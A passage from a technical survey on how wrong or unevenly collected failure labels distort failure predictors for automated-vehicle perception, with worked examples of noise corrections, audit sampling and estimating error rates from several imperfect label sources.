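The same paper gives conditions under which wrong labels don't change the ranking. The error rates must depend on the input only through a score that orders inputs by true risk, and they must be highest for uncertain cases, where the failure probability is near 50%. The gap ρ1 − ρ0 must also not grow with the risk. Menon and his co-authors consider noise that peaks at uncertain cases reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on ambiguous images. The fog example violates the condition on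 the gap, which grows from 9 percentage points in clear air to 89 in fog. Failure labels probably violate this condition often, because whatever makes perception fail tends to make the reference fail too.

Some input-dependent errors are much less harmful. Flips close to the error threshold, for example, mostly have the effect of a slightly blurred threshold.

### Which label source produces which errors

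| Label source | Typical false failures | Typical missed failures | Where both concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Loose boxes, unannotated objects | Objects that annotator and detector both overlook | Small, hidden or briefly visible objects |
| Second sensor | Misalignment, missing returns | Failures that both sensors share | Object edges, bends, fog, dark or shiny surfaces |
| Later frames | Mixed-up tracks, errors in estimated motion | Errors that last for the whole recording | Crowds, moving objects, unfamiliar objects |
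| Outcomes | Planner faults, cautious drivers | Errors that happened to do no harm | Junctions for false failures, empty roads for missed ones |

Human annotation comes closest to constant rates of wrong labels when annotators start from blank images and developers assign the images at random. Outcome labels are furthest from this, because a missed pedestrian is more likely to lead to a takeover at a busy crossing than on an empty road, and the two scenes look different in the camera image. The rate of false failures also varies between scenes, because some of the collision causes listed in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, such as misclassified terrain, are more common in some places than others.

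### Corrections for known error rates

If the rates are constant and known, a developer can train on the wrong labels and solve the formula afterwards. With g for the predictor's output, the true failure probability is

η = (g − ρ0)/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

In the first example, this correction turns the average output of 2.38% back into 2%. The next table shows the results of correcting the same output when the developer assumes the wrong rates and the real rates are still 1% and 30%.

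| Assumed ρ0 | Assumed ρ1 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 40% | 2.3% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 1.5% | 30% | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 30% | Below zero |

An error of half a percentage point in ρ0 distorts the recovered probabilities more than an error of ten points in ρ1. *Improving Generalization of Deep Fault Detection Models* (2020) proposes training methods for fault detectors in technical systems that need only a rough upper limit on the label noise. It describes such a limit as realistic to obtain. When failures are rare, however, a rough limit is not precise enough to recover probabilities by correcting for ρ0 and ρ1.

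Other corrections change the training itself. Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with combinations of ℓ1, the loss the predictor's output would receive if the correct label were "failure", and ℓ0, the loss it would receive if the correct label were "no failure".

| Recorded label | Corrected loss | With ρ0 = 1% and ρ1 = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | [(1 − ρ0)ℓ1 − ρ1ℓ0] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) | 1.43ℓ1 − 0.43ℓ0 |
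| No failure | [(1 − ρ1)ℓ0 − ρ0ℓ1] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) | 1.01ℓ0 − 0.01ℓ1 |

The errors cancel on average. A true failure gets the label "failure" 70% of the time and "no failure" 30% of the time, and weighting the two rows by these shares gives exactly ℓ1. The same calculation for a correct output gives ℓ0.

The minus signs cause trouble in practice with cross-entropy, because ℓ0 grows without limit as the output approaches one. A large network that memorises the labelled failures can therefore push the corrected loss towards minus infinity without learning anything useful. The proof by Natarajan and colleagues requires a bounded loss, so it does not cover cross-entropy.

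*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended this method to deep networks with many classes and compared it with an alternative called forward correction. During training, forward correction converts the network's output g into ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)g and compares the result with the recorded label. The output that fits the labels best is then the true probability η, and the loss never becomes negative. Forward correction did better in their experiments on images and film reviews. Patrini and colleagues considered estimating the error rates to be the bottleneck, which the section on checking label sources covers.

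A simpler option is to weight the labels. Natarajan and colleagues give every failure label the weight 1 − a and every other label the weight a, where

a = (1 − ρ1 + ρ0)/2.

In the example, a is 0.355, so a failure label counts 1.8 times as much as a "no failure" label. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a true failure probability of 50%. Other scores remain distorted, since a true probability of 10% gives a score of 13%, and one of 90% gives 76%. If the rates are unknown, Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing the weight by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. If the criterion is plain accuracy, the held-out labels need to be cleaner than the training labels, because selecting on labels with the same errors favours making no correction.

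If the rates vary with the input, the same formulas apply with ρ0(z) and ρ1(z) in place of the constants. In fog, the learned probability of 2.8% is corrected to 20% if the developer assumes the correct ρ1 of 90%, but to 13% at an assumed 85% and 45% at an assumed 95%. A single average rate does not solve the problem. If a tenth of the driving takes place in fog, the overall missed-failure rate is 52%, and correcting with that rate gives 3.8% in both fog and clear air. This is the right base rate for the whole dataset, but it does not recover the tenfold difference between the two conditions.

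### Confirmed failures and unlabelled moments

Sometimes a developer can be sure of the failure labels but not of the others, for example after confirming by replay that perception errors caused certain takeovers. The false-failure rate is then zero. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, treat all remaining moments as unlabelled, meaning that some of them are failures nobody has confirmed. If c is the share of true failures that get confirmed, the central formula shrinks to cη(z), so that

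η = g/c.

In the fleet example, replay confirmed 20 of 1,000 perception errors, so c is 2%. A score of 0.1% therefore corresponds to a true failure probability of 5%. A developer who only needs a ranking can use g as it is.

Elkan and Noto also describe a version with a second round of training. Each unlabelled moment enters the training set twice, once as a failure with weight w and once as a success with weight 1 − w, where

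w = [(1 − c)/c] · [g/(1 − g)].

The moment with a score of 0.1% gets a failure weight of 4.9%. This is slightly below 5% because the lack of a confirmation is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

A test of dividing by c, the share of positives that are labelled, used 500 artificial positive examples and 1,000 negative ones, with only a fifth of the positives labelled. Twenty labelled examples in a validation set gave an estimate of 0.193 for c, close to the real value of 0.2. The resulting classifier nearly matched one trained on complete labels wherever the data was dense.

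The method assumes that every true failure is equally likely to be confirmed, which rarely holds for takeovers. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians, both on the road and at the kerb. A miss leads to a takeover half the time if the pedestrian is on the road, but only once in 200 times at the kerb.

| | Pedestrian on the road | Pedestrian at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | 10% | 10% |
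| Learned probability | 5% | 0.05% |
| After dividing by c = 2% | 250% | 2.5% |

Elkan and Noto point out that g can never exceed c if their assumption holds, so the impossible value of 250% is a useful warning. The estimate for the kerb is four times too low but looks plausible, so a developer would have no reason to question it.

According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods for unevenly selected positives require either each input's chance of confirmation or overly restrictive assumptions. The paper proposes a more general assumption about how positive examples get labelled. Some assumption is still necessary because, as in fog, the recordings alone are consistent with more than one level of risk.

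### Experiments with injected errors

Menon and colleagues (2016) tested how much input-dependent label errors harm classifiers that distinguish handwritten sixes from sevens. They flipped training labels with a probability that was highest for digits near the boundary between the two classes, imitating a person who confuses ambiguous digits. The test labels were clean. They trained two models, an ordinary linear model and Isotron, which alternates between adjusting a weighted sum of the pixels and fitting a rising curve that turns the sum into a probability.

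| Training labels flipped | Accuracy, linear model | Accuracy, Isotron |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 16% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 39% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| 45% | 68.7% | 80.9% |

Both models still performed well with 16% of the labels wrong. However, the experiment used two distinct classes and a kind of label error that preserves the ranking, so it gives little reason to expect that a predictor of rare failures would tolerate label errors concentrated in fog.

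A closer equivalent to a failure predictor is a detector that flags images unlike a classifier's training images. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) examines how such detectors behave when the classifier's training labels contain mistakes. It compares annotators' real mistakes with labels that a program flipped at random. It cites an earlier study in which random flips considerably weakened detectors that rely on repeated runs or several copies of a network.

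The paper also cites a benchmark in which networks memorised real annotation mistakes more readily than random label flips at the same overall rate. Developers who test a failure predictor's robustness by flipping labels at random may therefore underestimate the harm from real labelling mistakes. Memorising is a separate problem from the bias in the central formula. The formula describes a network that averages over many similar moments, whereas a network that memorises gives a single moment a high score because of one false label.

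### Testing on the same wrong labels

Wrong labels in the test set can make a good predictor look mediocre. In the first example, a perfect predictor would flag exactly the 2,000 true failures. Under the test labels, 600 of these alarms would count as false and the 980 false failures would count as missed, so the measured precision would be 70% and the measured recall 59%.

For the AUROC, Menon and colleagues derived an exact relation in 2015. Let α be the share of failure labels that are false and β the share of "no failure" labels that hide a true failure. If the error rates are constant, then

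measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) · true AUROC + (α + β)/2.

In the example, α is 0.41 and β is 0.006. A true AUROC of 0.9 is then measured as 0.73, one of 0.6 as 0.56, and a perfect predictor's as 0.79. The measured values move towards 0.5, and the best predictors drop the most, but the predictors' ranking stays the same. The size of the drop also depends on the base rate. If 20% of the moments were true failures, the same ρ0 and ρ1 would lower 0.9 only to 0.85, because a much smaller share of the failure labels would be false.

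Label errors that depend on the input can change how the predictor ranks inputs. Suppose a second sensor supplies the labels, with the rates for fog and clear air given above, and a time offset between the sensors also causes 20% of the correct outputs on bends to be labeled as failures.

| Condition | Moments | True failures | Labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10,000 | 2,000 | 280 |
| Bends in clear air | 10,000 | 200 | 2,140 |
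| Straight road in clear air | 80,000 | 1,600 | 2,224 |

One predictor raises an alarm whenever there is fog and another whenever the car is on a bend.

| Predictor | AUROC on true failures | AUROC on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in fog | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Alarm on bends | 0.48 | 0.69 |

A developer who trusted the labels would keep the wrong predictor. Testing on new roads would not reveal the mistake if the same pair of sensors supplied the labels. Correcting the score with the relation for constant rates makes the problem worse. With the overall values α = 0.61 and β = 0.02, it raises the bend predictor's score from 0.69 to 1.01, above the maximum possible score.

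This effect has been measured in language models, where an uncertainty score serves as the failure predictor and researchers test it against automatic labels of whether each answer is correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) compared eight scores under seven labeling methods. Many of the labels based on shared words or similar text depended on answer length, and so did many of the scores. Ranking answers by length alone did well under these labels, but it came last when another language model judged the answers, which was the method that agreed best with human annotators on 450 samples.

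Length has the same role here as the bends in the driving example. In object detection, the number of objects in a frame could have a similar effect, since annotators have more chances to miss an object in a crowded frame. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same language model for the verdicts and the uncertainty score, because the two would share errors. Developers run a similar risk if the model that suggests boxes to annotators also supplies the activations the failure predictor uses.

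Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, measured how much the ranking of uncertainty scores changes when verdicts are wrong. They had people judge four language models' answers to three sets of 100 questions, then ranked seven uncertainty scores by AUROC on these human verdicts. They repeated the ranking with automatic verdicts, grouped by how well they matched the human verdicts (F1). The table shows their results averaged over the combinations of model and question set.

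| Automatic verdicts | Average rank of the truly best score | Average rank of the truly worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Good (F1 above 0.7) | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Medium (F1 from 0.3 to 0.7) | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Bad (F1 below 0.3) | 4.4 | 4.1 |

A random order would put both the truly best and the truly worst score at rank 4 on average, so the bad verdicts contained almost no information about which score was best. In one combination, the truly best score had an average rank of 6.3 and the truly worst had 1.3. With only 100 questions per combination, some of the reordering is chance. But constant error rates would still leave the best score ahead on average, so much of the effect probably comes from verdict errors that correlate with the scores. Ilia and Aziz give the same explanation.

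A survey of 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation found that 61 used automatic verdicts on whether answers were correct, but only 14 of those had checked them against human verdicts. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that researchers can improve a favoured method's rank by choosing the verdict function that suits it. Developers of failure predictors have the same freedom when they choose a matching rule or an error threshold, so they should settle both before comparing predictors.

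As *Improving Generalization of Deep Fault Detection Models* points out, without a clean test set nobody can measure whether a correction for label noise has worked. Such a set can be small if it covers the right conditions. In the driving example, 500 carefully labelled moments from fog would contain about 100 true failures and 500 from bends would contain about 10, enough to show that the predictor that raises alarms on bends is the wrong one to keep.

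## Which recordings receive labels

A failure predictor trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong probabilities if the labelled recordings differ from what the robot will encounter later. Suppose a detector fails on 2% of new daytime frames and 20% of new night frames, but on only 1% of its own training frames, day or night, because it has memorised many of the answers. A predictor trained on the detector's training frames would learn that darkness doesn't affect the failure rate.

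### The perception system's own training data

*A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) reports that an overfitted image classifier's measured calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy, was close to zero on its training images alone. A failure predictor trained on the classifier's confidence or activations for those images would learn that a confident output is almost always correct.

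Hecker and colleagues, who labelled failures by comparing a driving model with a human driver, call a model's outputs on its own training set "too optimistic". They divided about 150,000 recorded sequences into three equal datasets. They trained the driving model on the first and the failure predictor on the second, then evaluated both on the third. The drawback is that the driving model learns from only a third of the recordings.

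Some evidence seems to contradict this advice. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability that an image classifier gives to the correct class. They trained it once on the classifier's own training images and once on a held-out tenth of the data. The table gives the average precision for finding the classifier's errors.

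| Data | Classifier's training images | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), simple network | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| CamVid (road scenes, per pixel) | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The held-out images did worse mainly because they contained too few errors. On MNIST, the classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both parts. At 98% accuracy, the 54,000 training images would supply 1,080 errors and the 6,000 held-out images only 120. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 95.6% on the training images and 66.0% on the held-out ones, or about 2,000 and 1,700 errors, and the held-out images no longer did worse. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) repeated the comparison with several runs. The drop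 from using held-out images on MNIST was far larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on CIFAR-100 was within that variation.

These results show that a held-out set needs enough failures to be useful, which is difficult with an accurate perception system. They don't show that training images are a good source of failure labels, because the comparison changes the amount of data as well as its origin. The target is also a probability, which carries more information than a yes/no label when the classifier is right.

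Developers who can't spare a third of their recordings can rotate the held-out part. They divide the drives into five groups, train five copies of the detector on four groups each, and label every group with the copy that didn't train on it, so every recording gets a held-out label. The copies train on less data than the final detector, so they probably fail slightly more often. Their internal activations also differ from the final detector's, so this method works best for predictors that use only sensor data.

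The third dataset is necessary because the predictor can overfit too. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), a network predicts whether a language model's answers are correct. As training continued, its Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) on unfamiliar question sets rose from 0.184 to 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%.

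### Places and conditions without labels

Held-out recordings can still omit conditions in which the robot will operate. Rabiee and Biswas argue that automatic labelling keeps unfamiliar inputs rare because robots gather training data wherever they are deployed. Their argument holds only where the supervisory sensor works, and their depth camera supplied no labels in bright sun.

Uneven coverage alone does less harm than missing coverage. If 90% of the labelled frames come from indoors and 10% from cloudy days outside, the predictor can still learn the right failure probability for cloudy days, given enough frames. It has no examples from bright sun, so its output there depends on which familiar scenes the image resembles. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022), about software that recognises what a driver is doing, likewise warns that confidence learned on a held-out set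 is reliable only while later data roughly resembles that set.

A fleet with a few lidar cars has a similar gap. If five of 200 cars carry lidar and all five work from one depot, the labels cover only the roads around it. The five cars may also be better maintained. If engineers recalibrate their cameras every week while cameras on the other 195 drift out of calibration for months, the tilted-camera error from the earlier example will be common in the fleet and almost absent from the labels. Moving the lidar units between cars and depots will help, but more driving by the same five cars won't.

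Narrow coverage matters less for a robot that repeats the same routes. According to Rabiee and Biswas, Gurău and colleagues built a single-environment predictor that uses the robot's location as well as its sensor data to learn from earlier failures there.

### Few failures, many copies

A million frames recorded at ten frames a second cover about 28 hours of driving. At one failure per 10,000 frames, about 100 of them are failures. If each failure lasts a second, those 100 frames come from only ten separate events, such as an encounter with an unlit cyclist or a reflection in a shop window.

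A hundred independent failures would determine the failure rate to within about 20%. Ten events are compatible with anything from 0.5 to 1.8 failed frames per 10,000. In general, n failed frames from events of m frames each are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)κ]

independent frames, where κ is the correlation between frames of the same event. With κ = 0.8, the 100 frames are worth 12. Recording 30 frames a second instead of ten would triple the number of failed frames but add no events. Collecting 1,000 events at this rate would take about 2,800 hours of driving.

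Repetition also makes it easy to overestimate a predictor. If a developer assigns a random 20% of frames to the test set, the chance that a failed test frame is joined there by all nine other frames of its event is about one in two million. Almost every failed test frame therefore has a near copy in the training data, and a predictor can score well by memorising ten backgrounds. To measure whether it can recognise a new failure, developers have to put all the frames from a drive in the same set. They also have to keep drives whole when choosing the perception system's training data, because a detector trained on one frame of a drive has trained on a near copy of the next.

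Keser and Knoll don't say whether they kept images from the same drive together when they split KITTI. Their AUROC was lower on BDD100K, which takes each annotated image from a different video and so avoids near copies. Near copies in KITTI could account for part of the difference, but BDD100K's greater variety is at least as plausible an explanation.

How to split recordings between training and testing depends on what the test is for. Rabiee and Biswas kept each drive whole and included every type of terrain in both sets, so their scores apply to new drives over types of terrain seen in training. To estimate performance in a new town, a developer would have to keep all recordings from one town out of training and test on those.

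With ten events, a 20% test set contains about two, so the measured recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Cross-validation by drive tests on all ten. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) similarly uses five-fold cross-validation for language models, keeping prompts with the same intent in the same fold, just as cross-validation by drive keeps a drive's frames together. It also spreads failures evenly over the folds, which helps when a fold might otherwise contain none.

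### Collecting failures with triggers

Fleets can collect rare failures faster if each car keeps a short rolling recording and saves it only when something suspicious happens. The trigger might be hard braking, a takeover (as in Kuhn's recordings), a mismatch between camera and radar, or an object that vanishes from the detections for a few frames.

In an invented fleet, triggers save 40% of the ten-second stretches with a perception failure and 0.1% of the others.

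| | With a failure | Without a failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stretches driven | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 0.1% |
| Saved by triggers | 4,000 | 9,990 | 29% |

Developers now have to label 14,000 stretches instead of ten million. But the predictor may learn to recognise the trigger instead of the failure. If every failure in the training set comes from hard braking and every success from ordinary driving, the predictor can separate them by the way the image dips when a car brakes. The training set therefore also needs successes that set off the same triggers.

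Many developers go further and balance the two classes. *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Log-based Failure Prediction* (2023), which predicts failures from software logs, repeats failure cases until they make up half of the training set. It sets the test data aside first, so copies of one failure can't end up in both sets. But repetition adds no new events, so it makes memorising more likely. *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (2022) instead repeatedly trains on one set and tests on another, alternating between pairs whose sets differ in their share of errors and pairs whose sets differ in their kind of input.

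### Correcting the odds

Triggers and balancing both inflate the predictor's output. Let b be the natural base rate and b′ the share of failures in the training set. For an output g, the true failure probability q satisfies

q/(1 − q) = [g/(1 − g)] · [b/(1 − b)] · [(1 − b′)/b′].

This is the earlier weighted-loss formula in reverse, since repeating every failure w times has the same effect as multiplying its loss by w. With a balanced training set, the last factor is 1, so at a base rate of 0.1% the correction divides the odds by 999.

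| Output after balanced training | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

A robot that should slow down at a true risk of 5% needs an alarm limit of 98.1%. Near that limit, small errors in the output greatly change the implied risk, because an output of 98% corresponds to a true risk of 4.7% and an output of 99% to 9%. The correction also requires a good estimate of b. A random sample of 10,000 independent moments would contain about ten failures, which leaves b uncertain by a factor of nearly two in either direction.

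Balancing the test set is a worse mistake, because it changes the reported precision. Suppose a predictor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct outputs. On a balanced test set, 95% of its alarms are right, but when only 0.1% of outputs are failures, fewer than 2% of its alarms are right.

The formula assumes that the saved failures and successes are random samples of all failures and all successes. Triggers break this assumption. If a trigger that fires when sensors disagree saves half of the failures in clear air but only a twentieth of those in fog, the corrected risk will be too low in fog. If no trigger fires when the detector misses a wheelchair user, the training set contains no such failure. The predictor's output for those scenes then approaches zero, and the formula cannot correct this because multiplying odds of zero by any factor gives zero.

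A more robust design saves every triggered stretch and a random sample of one in 1,000 of the others, and gives each sampled stretch a weight of 1,000 in training. On average, the weighted data then has the natural proportions in every condition, so it needs no odds correction. In the invented fleet, the sample would include about six of the 6,000 failures that set off no trigger. Those six would show that the triggers miss many failures, but they are too few to learn what the missed failures have in common. A type of failure that occurred 500 times without a trigger would have a 61% chance of being absent from the sample.

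### When labels go stale

After updating the perception system, developers can often replace the outdated failure labels without driving again. They run the new version on the stored sensor data and compare its output with the reference.

| Label source | Still usable | To be recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Annotated boxes | Detections and matching |
| Second sensor | Its recorded measurements | Perception output and comparison |
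| Later frames | Raw recordings | Perception output, and any reference derived from it |
| Comparison with a human driver | Recorded steering and speed | The model's decisions |
| Takeovers and collisions | Nothing directly | The drive itself, on the road or in simulation |

Takeovers are the exception because the old perception system influenced where the car went. A new version might have found the cyclist earlier, and then the driver would not have braked. A human did all the driving in Hecker and colleagues' recordings, so researchers can test any later driving model on them.

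Relabelling requires the raw sensor data, in unbroken sequences if the perception system uses earlier frames. If engineers move or replace a camera, the old images no longer match what the new system will receive. A predictor that reads the detector's activations, like Keser and Knoll's, needs new inputs as well as new labels. Retraining it takes little compute because their network has only 1.8 million parameters.

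Even when recordings are complete, the triggers collected the old version's failures. Suppose the old version failed 10,000 times on a set of roads, and the new version corrects 7,000 of those failures but introduces 2,000 new ones. Relabelling the triggered recordings can find some of the 3,000 old failures that persist, but few of the 2,000 new ones, which make up 40% of the new version's 5,000 failures.

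The other problem arises when developers add the collected failures to the detector's training set. The retrained detector then gets many of those scenes right because it has trained on them, so relabelling marks them as successes. The predictor would learn that unlit cyclists are no longer a risk, although the detector may still miss the next one. Developers can avoid this by reserving some of the triggered drives for the failure predictor before retraining the detector.

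## Checking and combining label sources

To correct for wrong labels, a developer needs estimates of the false-failure rate ρ0 and the missed-failure rate ρ1. The most direct way to get them is an audit sample, a small random set of recorded moments that people judge far more carefully than they could the whole dataset.

### Drawing the audit sample

Auditors should see the data from every sensor and the frames before and after each moment, but not the recorded label or any suggested boxes. Developers should sample labelled failures and labelled successes separately. If 2.4% of labels are failures, 1,000 moments drawn at random from the whole dataset would include only about 24 labelled failures.

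Let N₁ be the number of labelled failures and N₀ the number of labelled successes. As before, α is the share of failure labels that are false, and β is the share of "no failure" labels that hide a true failure. The audit measures α and β, and from these follow

ρ0 = αN₁ / [αN₁ + (1 − β)N₀]

ρ1 = βN₀ / [βN₀ + (1 − α)N₁].

The next table uses the earlier dataset of 100,000 moments with 2,380 labelled failures, in which the real rates are 1% and 30%.

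| Audited moments | Label errors found | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 labelled failures | 206 false failures | ρ0 = 1.0% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| 500 labelled successes | 3 missed failures | ρ1 = 30% | 8% to 55% |
| 5,000 labelled successes | 31 missed failures | ρ1 = 30% | 23% to 38% |

Five hundred labelled successes say almost nothing about ρ1. With that result, the base rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 3.1%.

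The audit needs the fewest moments in the conditions where a label source is worst. In the earlier fog example, the source missed 90% of the failures, so 18.5% of the "no failure" labels in fog were wrong. Auditing 200 of those labels would reveal about 37 missed failures and give an estimate of ρ1 in fog between 86% and 92%. It is therefore practical to audit a separate sample for each condition.

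Sampling suspicious moments more heavily also saves work. Suppose a score, such as the number of small objects in the frame, identifies a tenth of the labelled successes that contains 80% of the missed failures. Auditing 1,000 moments from that tenth and 1,000 from the rest, then weighting each group's result by the group's size, estimates the rate of missed failures as precisely as auditing about 3,900 moments at random.

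Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly call 0.5% of correct outputs failures, an audit of 5,000 labelled successes will report 25 spurious failures on top of the 31 real ones, and the estimate of ρ1 will rise from 30% to 44%. A second person should recheck every failure the audit finds, which is only a few dozen cases. Rechecking cannot reveal a pedestrian whom no sensor recorded.

### Auditing only the flagged cases

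Auditing only the labelled failures cannot show how many failures the labels missed, although each check has a good chance of finding an error. Suppose a developer checks all 2,380 labelled failures and finds that 1,400 are true and 980 are false. The following datasets would all give that result.

| Missed failures among the labelled successes | True failures in total | ρ1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 0% |
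| 600 | 2,000 | 30% |
| 5,600 | 7,000 | 80% |

This problem also arises in medicine. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) consider it generally inadequate to assess a new test by following up only people with abnormal early results.

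A developer with two label sources can check everything that either one flags and compare how many failures each finds. This can show that one source finds twice as many failures as the other, but not what share of all failures either one finds.

### Estimating error rates without a trusted reference

When careful judging costs too much, or no reference is good enough to count as the truth, developers can try to estimate the error rates from how often several imperfect sources agree.

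Two yes/no sources produce four combinations of labels. Because their shares add up to 100%, they provide only three independent numbers, which are not enough to determine the five unknowns: the base rate, and ρ0 and ρ1 for each source. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) give an example in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*. Among 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, a stool examination for a parasite was positive in 40 people, a blood test in 125, and both in 38. These counts fit equally well if the stool examination is perfect and 25% of the people are infected, if the blood test is perfect and 77% are infected, or if everyone is infected and both tests miss many cases.

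With R sources there are 2ᴿ − 1 free shares and 2R + 1 unknowns, so three sources give seven of each. The seven equations have a solution if the sources' errors are independent given the truth. This means that when one source misses a true failure, it does not change the chance that another misses it, and the same holds for wrongly labeling correct outputs as failures.

Under that assumption, two sources agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth. The excess share of moments that sources i and j both flag is

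π(1 − π)JᵢJⱼ,

where π is the base rate and J is 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 for each source. Comparing the three pairs shows how informative each source is relative to the others. The share of moments that all three flag then determines π.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a "slow but sure" way to compute such estimates.

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional truth.
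2. Compute each source's ρ0 and ρ1 against it.
3. From those rates, compute the probability that each moment is a true failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the vote, until the numbers stop changing.

Walter and Irwig applied the same statistical model to three experienced readers, who checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for a thickened lining of the lungs.

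| | Missed by reader 1 | Missed by reader 2 | Missed by reader 3 | Workers with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the majority vote | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| Statistical model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 5.4% |

The majority vote makes the readers look more accurate than they are because it overlooks every worker whom two readers missed. By the model's estimates, these are 19% of the workers with the condition. But the model's miss rates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points because only about 90 of the 1,692 workers had the condition. Estimates for rare perception failures would be just as uncertain unless the dataset were very large.

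Two sources are enough if the data includes two groups with different base rates, as Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. Each group supplies three independent proportions, giving six in total to estimate two base rates and four error rates. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district, where they estimated that 2.7% of people were infected, and in a sanatorium, where they estimated 72%. The tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The researchers who supplied the sanatorium data had found 3.0% and 3.3% among 362 patients with proven tuberculosis. These figures agree well, but the check is not fully independent and covers only missed cases.

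The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both groups, as *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) points out. For failure labels, the two groups could be quiet and busy roads in similar light and weather. Day and night would be a poor choice, because darkness changes the error rates of the label sources as well as the base rate.

### What correlated errors do to the estimate

Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The bases of label sources are often related. In an invented dataset of 100,000 moments, 1,000 failures happen in fog and 1,000 in clear air. A lidar and annotators working from camera images each find 90% of the failures in clear air but 10% in fog, while a radar finds 60% in both. None of the three records a false failure, and their errors are independent within each kind of weather. Over the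 whole dataset, however, a failure that the annotators missed probably happened in fog, so the lidar probably missed it too.

| | Actual value | Three-source estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 2,000 | 1,220 |
| Found by annotators | 50% | 82% |
| Found by lidar | 50% | 82% |
| Found by radar | 60% | 60% |
| False failures recorded by radar | 0 | 468 |

The estimate treats the close agreement between annotators and lidar as a sign of accuracy, so it rejects most of what only the radar detected. The seven estimated values reproduce the seven observed shares exactly, so no test of fit can reveal the mistake.

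A fourth source would allow such a test, because it gives 15 shares to estimate nine unknowns. According to Dendukuri and Joseph, estimating the dependence takes at least four sources or outside knowledge about them. With fewer than four, the result depends on that knowledge no matter how much data there is. Estimating separately for fog and clear air would solve the problem in this example, but only because the weather was recorded, and some causes of shared failures always go unrecorded.

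Using several neural networks as label sources doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found that some networks for the same vision task made correlated errors even when their training data and architecture differed. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more effectively but did not remove it.

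### Tests on car sensors

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, tried this approach for the sensors of automated cars. An earlier overview of the project, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), explains the model. The model covers one limited area near the car. At each moment the area either contains an object or doesn't, and each sensor either reports one or doesn't. If the perception system under study is among the sources, the calculation gives its error rates directly.

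On synthetic data, the method recovered the correct reliabilities as long as it adequately modeled the dependence between sensors. Berk and colleagues say the main challenge is checking that model without a reference.

Real sensors report lists of objects, so a program first has to match reports of the same object. *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) did this by tracking the objects, clustering the tracks from different sensors, and converting the result to yes/no data. Matching errors can look like sensor errors. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared reliability estimates for five overlapping sensors with human labels and a high-resolution lidar. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability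 Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) got close estimates on Waymo recordings with some parameter settings but not with others.

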